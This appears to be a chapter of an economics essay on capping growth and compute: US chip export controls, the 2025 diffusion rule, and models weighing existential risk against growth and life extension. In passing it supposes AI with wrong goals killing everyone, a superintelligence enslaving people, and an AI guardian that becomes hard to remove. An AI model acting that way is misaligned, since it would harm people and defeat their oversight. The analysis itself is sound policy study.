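American export controls on chips are the nearest modern equivalent of a compute cap. In October 2022, the Commerce Department banned exports to China of the best AI chips and many of the machines for making them. It wanted to slow China's military use of AI and supercomputers. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the president's national security adviser, had said it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead, and that the United States should keep as large a lead as it could. In the terms used earlier, he was replacing a cap on China's share with something closer to a cap on its level.

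Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, designed slower versions that complied with the rules. The government banned those in October 2023, and Nvidia produced another, the H20. The government restricted the H20 in April 2025, then allowed it again in July.

For American companies, the losses have been large in dollars but small compared with their growth. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion on H20 chips and orders in the spring of 2025. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated in 2024 that export controls aimed at China had reduced the stock market value of the affected American suppliers by $130 billion. They also found that these suppliers lost revenue and did not replace it with sales elsewhere. Yet Nvidia's revenue more than doubled in the year to January 2025, to about $130 billion. It could sell almost every advanced chip it could get made, so a chip that did not go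 to China usually went to another buyer. The lost Chinese sales would matter more if supply caught up with demand.

The cost to China is much harder to estimate. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on chips, not money. But in January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best American ones. Chinese companies had stockpiled chips, rented them in other countries and trained their models more efficiently. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers also brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024.

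There is no good direct estimate of the effect on Chinese GDP, but the growth forecasts discussed earlier give a sense of scale. The 13% gain by 2060 in Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario is roughly 0.4% a year. If the controls keep China one year behind, its GDP would be about 0.4% lower, or around $75 billion a year. If AI brings explosive growth instead, a year's delay could cost many times as much. Economists at the International Monetary Fund have estimated that a far broader technological split between the world's main economies could cost many countries about 5% of GDP.

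But China has also gained a reason to build its own chip industry. Its government has told companies to avoid some Nvidia chips even when the United States allowed their sale. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese producer, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, a small fraction of what Nvidia makes. Even so, Chinese companies now have a large protected market in which to improve.

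### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to extend the controls to the whole world. Its diffusion rule sorted countries into three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany | Almost unrestricted |
| 2 | Most other countries, including India, Brazil, Poland, Switzerland and the Gulf states | About 50,000 chips per country through 2027, with exceptions |
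| 3 | China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes | Practically none |

A middle-tier country's limit could double if its government signed a security agreement with Washington, and approved companies could import more. Small orders did not count towards the limit. The rule also required large American cloud companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, and it restricted exports of the most advanced AI models.

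This was the closest any government has come to imposing the growth cap of a protective monopoly. One state would have capped compute for most of the world but not for itself. The cap was meant partly to stop China from getting chips through other countries and partly to keep the most powerful AI systems in friendly hands.

The rule never took full effect. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-class. Nvidia had lobbied hard against it, and several governments in the middle tier, including some EU members, had complained.

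The rule was never enforced, so nobody can measure how much it would have harmed third countries, but it would have affected some far more than others. It would have limited a country to 50,000 chips over three years, which would cost $1.5 billion at around $30,000 each. Most poor countries would have bought far fewer by 2027 and would have lost little. The United Arab Emirates, however, reached a preliminary agreement with Washington in May 2025 that could let it import up to 500,000 chips a year, ten times the rule's three-year limit. A ceiling on compute therefore hurts ambitious middle powers first, and poor countries only later, if they catch up.

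Washington has since loosened the controls on China too. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a previously banned chip far stronger than the H20, if the U.S. government received 25% of the revenue. Rules issued in January 2026 allowed such sales case by case and limited the total to half of what Nvidia sold to American customers. Nvidia's newest chips remained banned.

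### Caps and rivals

Rivalry helped end each of these caps. The Western Allies needed West Germany against the Soviet Union. Foreign fleets broke the Tokugawa system, and Japan left the naval treaty to compete with the United States. The officials who loosened the chip controls argued that if American companies did not supply the world, Huawei would. A guardian without rivals would not face this pressure, so its caps could last much longer than most of these did. The best comparison is Tokugawa Japan, where the government had no serious challenger at home and kept its restrictions for two centuries.

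The four historical cases are a poor guide to the total cost of a growth cap, and they probably understate it. The German limits ended before they held back much production, and the chip controls have applied for only a few years, so neither has had time to cause compounding losses. None of the four cases capped a country's income directly. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted longer than most of them, but it limits weapons.

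Pressure from rivals also forced governments to correct their mistakes. The Allies set the German steel limit too low even for their own purposes, and they changed it within a year and a half because they were paying for the consequences and needed German help. The United States withdrew the diffusion rule partly because middle-tier countries could turn to China. If a guardian set its limits badly, nobody could make it reconsider.

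## Is a world held at one level of technology safe?

A growth cap is worthwhile only if it makes people safer, and holding technology at one level might not. The world already has nuclear weapons and laboratories that can alter viruses. A freeze would prevent new dangers, but people would live with the existing ones indefinitely, without the later inventions that might have reduced them.

### State risk and transition risk

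In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risk from transition risk. State risk grows the longer the world stays at a given level of technology. Transition risk comes from the step to a new technology, however long the step takes. Nuclear arsenals mainly pose state risk, because a false alarm could start a war in any year that missiles are on alert. Switching on the first AI system that could outwit its makers would mainly pose transition risk.

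The same technology can pose both state risk and transition risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a model of how to pace AI, separates the danger of having an AI model in use from the danger of training a stronger one. Slower development prolongs exposure to the models already in use without making each training step safer. A pause avoids the danger from training while it lasts, but the exposure continues. By the same logic, a permanent freeze would avoid all future transition risk but leave people with today's state risk for ever.

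### Why a permanent freeze ends in catastrophe

In the very long run, that is a bad trade. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, show why with a simple model. (Philip Trammell is an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner used to work at OpenAI.)

1. The hazard rate, δ (delta), depends only on the level of technology, A. It is always above zero, but it can rise or fall as technology advances, because new technology includes vaccines as well as engineered viruses.
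2. Adding up the hazard over all future years gives the cumulative risk, X. On a graph of the hazard rate over time, X is the area under the curve.
3. The chance of never having a catastrophe is e^(−X). If X is 0.5, the chance is 61%. If X is infinite, the chance is zero.
4. Under a permanent freeze, A never changes, so δ never changes either. The area under the curve is a rectangle that goes on for ever, and X is infinite however small δ is.

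Suppose the hazard stays at 0.1% a year, a much-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change. Over 1,000 years, the yearly hazards add up to 1, and the chance of survival is e^(−1), or about 37%. Over 5,000 years, it is less than 1%. If the hazard instead started at 0.1% and halved every century, it would add up to only 0.14 over all time, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe forever would be 87%. Long-term survival therefore requires a hazard that keeps falling towards zero, and a freeze prevents new technology from lowering it.

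To find out how the speed of progress affects risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add up the hazard by level of technology instead of by year. If technology advances by Ȧ units a year, the world spends 1/Ȧ years on each unit, so

X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

where the integral runs over every level of technology from today's upwards. Because speed is in the denominator, faster progress lowers the risk that people run at each level. For example, suppose the world has to cross a stretch of technology where the hazard is 0.2% a year. If the crossing takes a century, the chance of catastrophe is 18%. If it takes fifty years, the chance is 9.5%. If the world stops halfway, catastrophe is only a matter of time.

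In this model, faster progress does not make the world more dangerous in the long run, because the world would have to pass through the risky levels of technology anyway. People living through it might well think otherwise, since they would reach those levels sooner. Going backwards would not help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The yearly hazard might be much lower than now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and with enough repeats one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

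However, a guardian might reasonably care more about the next few centuries than about all of time. One commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x-risk and growth*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that stagnation might be better if risk is low today and growth would raise it to a high peak before it falls. If passing through the peak carried a 50% chance of catastrophe, stagnation with a 0.1% annual risk would offer better odds of survival for almost 700 years. In slides for a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

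### Richer societies buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason, absent from the simple model, to expect the hazard to fall as technology advances. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their wellbeing and they have more to lose, so they become willing to give up more for safety. Risk could therefore rise at first and later fall, as some kinds of pollution have in countries that grew rich. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve.

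In the extended model, people consume a fraction x of what their technology could produce, so C = Ax. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning profitable but dangerous activities. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β

where δ̄ is a constant, α measures how fast technology raises the hazard, and β measures how fast sacrifices lower it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the model with α = 1 and β = 2. Doubling technology then doubles the hazard if x stays the same, while halving x cuts the hazard to a quarter.

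With these values, a cap on wealth could make safety expensive. A frozen world has to give up 29% of its consumption to halve its hazard, while a growing world can do so without anyone becoming poorer, by doubling its technology and spending the entire gain on safety.

In the simulation, a planner weighs consumption against survival and discounts the future at 2% a year. At first people are too poor for giving up any consumption for safety to be worthwhile, so the yearly risk of catastrophe rises with technology. It reaches about 0.1% today, peaks around 25 years from now, and then falls towards zero. The chance of never having a catastrophe from today on is about 65%. A world frozen at a risk of 0.1% a year would accumulate the same total risk in about 430 years, and would still face 0.1% every year after that.

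Faster growth helps slightly in this model by shortening the dangerous period. A sudden ten-year leap in technology today would raise the chance of survival by only 0.7 percentage points. Expecting faster growth also gives a planner more reason to protect the future, because it makes that future more valuable. A freeze would weaken that reason by making the future poorer.

Even slow growth may not be enough. With the values from the simulation, survival is possible only if technology eventually grows faster than the fifth power of time. Steady exponential growth meets that condition, but a cap that let technology advance by a fixed amount each year would not.

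The result also depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. The simulation sets it at 1.5. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard falls too slowly, and catastrophe is eventually certain even under the best policy. The happiness research discussed earlier fits γ = 1 better than γ = 2, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite other economic evidence for values above 1.

Rich societies show some sign of behaving as the model predicts. Clancy interprets the sharp rise in research spending on alternative energy as part of a "pivot to safety". But the pivot has barely begun for existential risks. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that, as of 2020, the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing them, little more than a cent per person. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the true sacrifice is much larger because it includes the income people forgo through regulation.

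### When slower growth is safer

In the abstract of the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the least risky growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". A guardian that held growth below that rate would make people both poorer and less safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticise earlier economic models for treating stagnation as perfectly safe, which it would be only if no existing technology carried any risk.

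Their conclusion is weaker if most of the risk comes from transitions. Suppose the hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ (zeta). When ζ = 1, doubling the speed doubles the hazard but halves the time, so the total risk stays the same, as in Jones's model of AI risk. Each new technology is like a pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, and the time between pulls doesn't matter. When ζ = 2, doubling the speed quadruples the hazard and halves the time, so the total risk doubles. This could happen with AI if developers had too little time to understand one system before they built the next.

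When there is both state risk and steep transition risk, the safest speed lies between standing still and going as fast as possible. For example, if state risk and transition risk at today's pace are both 0.1% a year and ζ = 2, today's pace is the safest. If transition risk at today's pace were 10% a year instead, the safest pace would be a tenth of today's. The safest rate remains positive as long as there is any state risk, according to a passage from the December 2025 version reproduced in *Strategy*, a business blog post by 2PM.

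But a positive rate can still be very low. A tenth of 2% growth is 0.2% a year, roughly the pace of late Tokugawa Japan. The argument therefore counts heavily against a permanent ceiling on technology, but much less against a strict limit on how fast it advances.

Faster growth can also be dangerous if it speeds up risky technologies but not protective ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety policies improve on a fixed schedule, so the hazard after t years is A/(1+t)², where A is the level of technology. If A grows as (1+t)^0.5, the cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is 14%. If A grows as (1+t)^1.5, the hazard still falls every year, but so slowly that the cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

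There are good reasons to expect this kind of imbalance. In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the minister Andrew Leigh argues that companies and states gain profits and strategic advantages from dangerous capabilities, while the benefits of safeguards mostly go to other people. Markets therefore produce too many dangerous capabilities and too few safeguards. A guardian could correct this by restricting the engineering of pathogens and leaving vaccines alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner would not object in principle, because they support targeted safety measures that do little harm to overall progress.

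### The guardian's reply

A guardian could object that the simple model treats the hazard at each level of technology as fixed, whereas a protective monopoly exists to lower it. Nuclear weapons would be far less dangerous if no two powers could fight a war with them. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of a 2019 draft of Aschenbrenner's work, one commenter points out that countries may spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. A guardian might remove that fear, which growth would not do. The guardian could also keep inventing protective technology itself, in which case the world's technology would not be completely frozen.

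This is a good reply, but a low constant hazard still leads to catastrophe eventually. The guardian can only postpone it, and the next table shows for how long.

| Yearly hazard | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 37% | 0.005% | Practically zero |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 90% | 37% | Practically zero |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 99% | 90% | 0.005% |
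| 0.0001% (1 in a million) | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

For a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 years, the hazard can be no higher than about 1 in 9,500 a year. For a million years, the limit is about 1 in 9.5 million a year.

How hard that would be depends on how dangerous the world is now. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, or about 0.18% a year. The guardian would have to cut that annual risk by a factor of 17 to give people a 90% chance of surviving a thousand years. The superforecasters in Clancy's study put the added chance of extinction from engineered pandemics at only 0.00016% a year. If all other risks were equally small, a long freeze would be fairly safe, but the only reason to impose one would be fear of future technologies.

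### What could still go wrong

Natural disasters limit how safe a frozen world could be. Researchers have estimated from the record of past catastrophes and the survival of other mammal species that the natural risk of human extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year. Even if the risk were that high, natural disasters would reduce the chance of surviving 1,000 years by only about 0.1%, but they would leave a 32% chance of surviving a million years.

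Leigh notes that technology has already reduced natural risks by improving the detection of asteroids and supervolcanoes. A freeze would prevent further improvements, such as a system to deflect large asteroids. But some of the people most worried about existential risk, including Ord, think such a system would be a bad idea because somebody could use it to steer an asteroid towards the Earth. Natural disasters are a weak argument against a freeze for at least the first few thousand years.

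Even if technology stopped changing, people would go on using up the richest ores and the most accessible oil, and bacteria would go on evolving resistance to existing antibiotics. The online essay *Safe Stasis Fallacy* gives the example of the movement against nuclear power, which delayed nuclear power while demand for energy kept growing, so more coal was burned. If a world with frozen technology still relied on fossil fuels, the hazard from climate change would rise. People could avoid that by using solar and nuclear power, which already exist. Depletion would probably make such a world poorer without destroying it, but a poorer world would have less to spend on safety.

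The guardian may be the largest remaining risk, because if a single world order fails, there is no outside civilisation to carry on. *Why safety is not safe* raises the same worry. The guardian could also survive and become a tyrant. According to Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration*, Ord counts a "world in chains", a global totalitarian regime that nobody can resist, as an existential catastrophe comparable to extinction. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher quoted in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, thinks a world government strong enough to ban advanced AI would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny.

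Nobody knows how likely a guardian would be to fail. The Tokugawa shoguns ruled for 265 years, which suggests a chance of falling of roughly 0.4% a year. If one fall in twenty led to an existential catastrophe, and people restored the guardian after each of the others, the hazard from this source alone would be 0.02% a year, and the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for 1,000 years would be 82%. An AI guardian might last much longer than a dynasty, but it would also be harder to remove if it went wrong.

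### Is the danger temporary?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hope for a growing world depends on the time-of-perils hypothesis, which goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan. The hypothesis is that existential risk is high now and will stay high for perhaps a few centuries, but will fall to a low level if humanity survives that long. If it is false, growth does not lead to safety, and a freeze sacrifices less.

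Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that it probably is false. Those who think risk is high today usually blame powerful new technologies, he points out, and future technologies will be more powerful still. The natural conclusion is that risk will go on rising. He considers several reasons to expect it to fall instead:

- **Humanity may become wiser.** Thorstad finds this too vague to support a large fall in risk. Even if all countries acted as one, he calculates, they would value survival at most about twenty times as much as a country with 5% of the world's people does now. He thinks the hypothesis needs an effect many times larger.
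- **Settlements on other planets may protect humanity.** They would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at only 1 in 10,000. The main dangers come from people and could follow them into space.
- **Wealth may pay for safety.** Thorstad considers this the best argument, but he objects that Aschenbrenner's 2020 version made consumption the source of danger. The risks that worry people most come from technology, and safety research can create new dangers of its own. Safety is also a global public good, so each country has a reason to leave the cost to others.

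Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model avoids the objection about consumption. In that model, technology raises the hazard directly, and risk still falls eventually because richer people accept stricter limits on its use. This is a fair answer on the modelling, but it doesn't address the public-goods problem, because they assume that a planner chooses the best policy for everyone. They acknowledge that real policy may be far from the best, but think it would have to fail badly and for a long time before slower growth became safer.

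A guardian could act as that planner, since it would have no other country to leave the cost to. Thorstad sets aside the possibility of AI ending the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single entity that manages its risks. If Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right that wealth makes safety affordable, this guardian should regulate dangerous technologies and let the economy grow.

If Thorstad is right that risk will probably not fall, a freeze looks better. At a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, civilisation would last an average of 1,000 years before a catastrophe. If growth led to a permanent hazard of 0.5% a year, the average would be about 200 years. Faster growth can likewise bring catastrophe forward in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model when γ is below 1, although catastrophe is then certain at either rate of growth.

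## How much risk would justify a cap for people now alive?

A permanent freeze on growth would benefit people now alive only if it spared them a one-off risk of roughly 8–25% of dying in a catastrophe, or a higher risk if growth would also have lengthened their lives. These figures take a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. Whether the cap would benefit people now alive matters because they would have to live under it, although many writers on existential risk care mainly about future generations.

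### The break-even test

A cap is worth having if

(1 − risk under the cap) × welfare under the cap > (1 − risk without it) × welfare without it

Risk here means the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, and welfare means how good people's lives are if they survive. The risk under the cap includes the dangers of existing technology and the chance that the guardian fails disastrously. The break-even risk is the risk without the cap at which capping and not capping are equally good for people now alive.

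With Jones's calibration, a year of life is worth 6.00 units if consumption is frozen at today's level. If a century of 2% growth arrived all at once instead, a year of life would be worth 7.98 units under log utility and 6.86 if γ = 2.

1. If the freeze removes all risk, its side of the test comes to 6.00.
2. Under log utility, the other side is (1 − r) × 7.98, where r is the risk without the freeze.
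3. The sides are equal when r = 1 − 6.00/7.98, or about 25%. With γ = 2, the answer is about 13%.
4. If a 5% risk remains under the freeze, its side falls to 5.70, and the break-even risk rises to about 29% under log utility and 17% with γ = 2.

If a century's growth arrives gradually, as it would in practice, and people discount wellbeing at 2% a year, the break-even risk falls to 14% under log utility and 8% with γ = 2. These percentages equal the shares of wellbeing that people would forgo under a freeze, because an immediate 14% risk of death reduces a person's expected wellbeing by 14%.

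Medical progress has the opposite effect. If the century of growth also made everyone's remaining life a quarter longer, the figures would rise from 25% to 40% and from 13% to 30%.

The danger would probably not all come at the start either. People now alive have about 40 years left on average, so roughly one in 40 of them dies each year. If we weight each future year by the share of them still alive, a freeze that removed all risk would break even at a hazard rate of 0.30% a year under log utility, or 0.18% with γ = 2. Any risk the guardian adds raises these thresholds by about the same amount.

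A freeze that eliminated all the existential risk in Ord's estimate, about 0.18% a year, would roughly break even if γ = 2, but would do more harm than good under log utility. No freeze could eliminate all of it, and some of the catastrophes Ord has in mind would leave survivors.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones asks how many years, T, people should run an AI that makes them richer but might kill them all. In his simple model, AI raises consumption by g = 10% a year and carries a yearly risk δ of human extinction. To simplify the mathematics, he assumes that all the growth and risk from those T years arrive at once, and that consumption then stays constant for ever.

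1. Running the AI for T years multiplies consumption by e^(gT), and everyone survives with probability e^(−δT).
2. One more year adds a fraction g to consumption, but carries a chance δ of losing everything.
3. Let v(c) be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the average American today it is 6. The expected loss from one more year of AI is then δ × v(c), and the gain is g.
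4. People should keep going while the gain is larger, and stop when v(c) = g/δ.

The size of the population and the discount rate drop out because they multiply both sides equally. What matters is how quickly v(c) rises as people get richer. Under log utility it is 6 + log c, where c is consumption relative to today's, so it rises slowly. With γ = 2 it is 7c − 1, which rises much faster. If the yearly risk is 1%, people should stop when v(c) reaches 10:

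| γ | Consumption when people stop (today = 1) | Years of AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

Under log utility, people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a two-in-three chance of becoming 55 times richer. But if the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should never switch the AI on, whatever the value of γ.

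The switch comes at a yearly risk of 1.67%, which is 10% divided by 6. Jones says that his values of 1% and 2% are "completely made up", and nobody could measure the real risk well enough to tell whether it is above or below 1.67%. A guardian that relied on this model under log utility would swing between accepting enormous risks and accepting none because of a difference too small for it to detect.

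Poorer people have more reason to gamble on growth, so rich and poor would disagree about how long to run the AI even if they agreed about the risk. In a country that consumes a tenth as much per person as the United States, a year of life is worth 3.7 years of consumption under log utility, compared with 6 for Americans. By Jones's formula, at a yearly risk of 2%, Americans should refuse to start the AI, but people in the poorer country should run it for 13 years and accept a total risk of 23%. A guardian that set one limit for everybody would have to overrule at least one of these groups.

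### When growth also lengthens lives

Jones's richer model lets growth arrive over time and puts the whole risk at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, growth is either 10% a year or infinite, and the death rate either stays the same or falls by half. The table gives the largest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
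|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption does not justify a 10% risk of extinction, but halving the death rate justifies a risk of more than 25%. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction risk are measured in the same units, so a person who would otherwise die of cancer can reasonably trade that risk for a risk of extinction.

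The figure of about 25% follows almost directly from the assumptions. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year on top of the death rate, so the total discount is 2% a year without AI and 1.5% if AI halves the death rate. The lower discount makes the future a third more valuable, even if nobody gets any richer. A 25% chance of losing that future exactly cancels the gain.

For cautious people, this changes the case for a cap more than any growth forecast does. But the result depends on AI halving the death rate, and no drug so far has come close to doing that.

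Jones notes that his models leave out safety research, which might lower the risk and could make it worth waiting. The models also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, since each person's own chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is much worse, and they should accept less risk than the table suggests.

### The case for risky surgery

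Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* makes the strongest argument for accepting high risks. It compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease. The patient might die on the table but will certainly die without the operation, and a successful one would bring many more years of better health. Critics of AI often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette instead, which is foolish because a person who doesn't play is safe.

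His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people live another 40 years on average. If it goes well, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

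(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The general condition is x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀), where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would rise to 67%.

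The 97% threshold assumes that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year. Bostrom also considers people who value each year 3% less than the one before. The same formula gives them a threshold of 44%, because they put little value on centuries they might reach. He also allows for people who value extra years less when they already have many. He points out that few would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them immediately.

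So even on a person-affecting view, the acceptable risk of death could be anywhere from a third to nearly 100%. If superintelligence would extend life, a permanent cap on AI is still hard to justify unless disaster is likely. If it would only make people richer, Jones's much lower thresholds apply.

### How long to wait

A choice between now and never leaves out the most sensible option, which is to wait until superintelligence is safer. Waiting costs lives too, as about one person in 40 dies each year. Suppose safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Bostrom's formula then gives a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk falls to

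(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s)

where s is the yearly rate of safety progress, compounded continuously. The next table applies this to three rates of progress and three starting risks.

| Safety progress per year | Launch once risk falls to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 9 years | 18 years |
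| 20% | 10% | 3 years | 7 years | 9 years |

Suppose the risk is 50% and research reduces it by 5% of its current level each year. Waiting another year lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points. In that year 2.5% of people die before the launch, but only half of them would have survived it, so the loss is 1.25 points and waiting is worthwhile. Once the risk has fallen to 32%, the gain and the loss are about equal.

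Short waits are best when research progresses either very fast or very slowly. Fast research soon lowers the risk, while very slow research barely lowers it and people die during the wait. The longest waits are best when progress is between these extremes and the starting risk is high. Under the model, never launching is best only if the risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it.

Bostrom expects safety progress to be fastest just after someone builds a system capable of superintelligence, because researchers could then test the actual system and use it to help them. He therefore recommends going "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before using it fully. A growth cap instead stops people from building the system, and a year of delay at that stage probably adds less safety.

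The best time to launch also depends on who you are. With safety progress of 5% a year, someone with eight years left to live should want to launch once the risk falls to 70%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it falls to 23%. Poor and sick people also have less to lose, so Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch.

Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but that selfish people who want to survive should accept even higher risks, since they also face death from old age. This worried Binder, because better safety techniques could encourage such people to launch AGI sooner.

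Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause could backfire, and some of them fit a protective monopoly well. The organisation that enforces the pause could turn totalitarian, or a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone deciding it should. The people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades, and their successors might feel the same. Competition would normally prevent this, he notes, but not if a single dominant actor controlled the timing, and a guardian is such an actor.

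### Objections to counting years of life

Bostrom's paper upset many people who had learned about existential risk from him. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that superintelligence could extend life enormously if it went well, but he objects to almost everything else about the calculation.

**It counts only people alive today.** Häggström cares about future generations, as Bostrom did in his earlier work. Bostrom acknowledges leaving them out, and has since said that he does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and is therefore worth working out separately. Häggström anticipates this defence but does not accept it. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, since policymakers may act on the conclusion and ignore the qualifications.

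**It measures wellbeing and leaves out what people want.** Many people want their children to live, or humanity to continue, even if they would not live to see it. Häggström expects that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of death in an AI catastrophe for a life of 1,000 years. Bostrom does consider concern for relatives, but he thinks its effects roughly cancel out, because old people may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake while young people may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake.

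That answers the point about relatives, but not the wish for humanity to continue, which always favours caution. In Bostrom's model, even a weak wish of this kind justifies a much longer wait. Suppose the risk starts at 50%, research reduces it by 5% a year, and people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make human survival more likely. They should then wait almost 22 years instead of nine, which would cut the risk at launch from 32% to 16%.

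Bostrom replies that governments do far more for their present citizens than for people who might live in the distant future. He is right, but citizens who care much less about the future than about themselves can still care about extinction.

**It ignores consent.** Häggström thinks nobody should take such a gamble unless a solid majority of the world's people agree. Bostrom has said that the processes that decide the outcome probably won't be fully legitimate anyway, so the practical question is how to improve the outcome at the margin. The demand for consent is reasonable, but it applies to a guardian too. A cap would take the chance away from people who want to accept the risk, such as patients with incurable diseases, without anyone having asked them.

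**Bostrom's model would justify killing 97% of people.** Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can also stand for the share of people who die. The model therefore equates a 97% chance that everyone dies with the certain death of 97% of people, with the other 3% living for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would think it monstrous to choose the second option. Yet the first is arguably worse, because the survivors in the second could rebuild.

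Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only what would raise life expectancy, not what is acceptable. It leaves out fairness and the lower value people may put on very distant years. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same. This is a fair defence of the paper, but the objection also applies to his more complicated models. For example, with a 50% starting risk and 5% yearly progress, the basic timing model allows a 32% chance of killing everyone.

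**It assumes that only superintelligence can make people live much longer.** Other medical research might also lengthen lives. If it raised average remaining life from 40 years to 80, the risk at which people should launch would fall from 32% to 18%, again with safety progress of 5% a year. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing would justify a longer wait, though he explores this only as a variation on his main results. A guardian could exempt medical research from the cap, since people who expect to live longer can wait longer to launch.

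Some critics also point out that there are worse outcomes than death. A badly designed superintelligence, or a few people who controlled a well-designed one, could enslave everyone else. Including such outcomes would lower the acceptable risk from AI, but it would also strengthen the case against giving a guardian unchallengeable power.

### A planner that may refuse AI altogether

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reaches a far more cautious conclusion than Jones or Bostrom. In its model, a benevolent planner has to decide whether to allow transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people. Growth stays at 1.75% a year unless AI also takes over the main decisions, because slow human decision-makers would hold it back. A takeover could raise growth to 30%, but AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone.

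The planner discounts wellbeing at 3% a year. The largest one-off risk it will accept depends almost entirely on γ:

| γ | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certain extinction |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer γ = 1.5, so they think AI is worth developing only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner would accept AI only if the delay were at least 196 years.

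In some versions the planner rejects the technology completely. The clearest case is when the hazard rate keeps rising as people get richer and nobody acts to reduce it. With γ = 1.5, faster growth then makes people only slightly happier while bringing extinction closer, and the planner refuses AI even if the link between wealth and danger is extremely weak. This is the best argument here for a cap on wealth itself. But it assumes that consumption causes the danger, an assumption Thorstad criticised in Aschenbrenner's earlier model, and that nobody spends any of the new wealth on safety.

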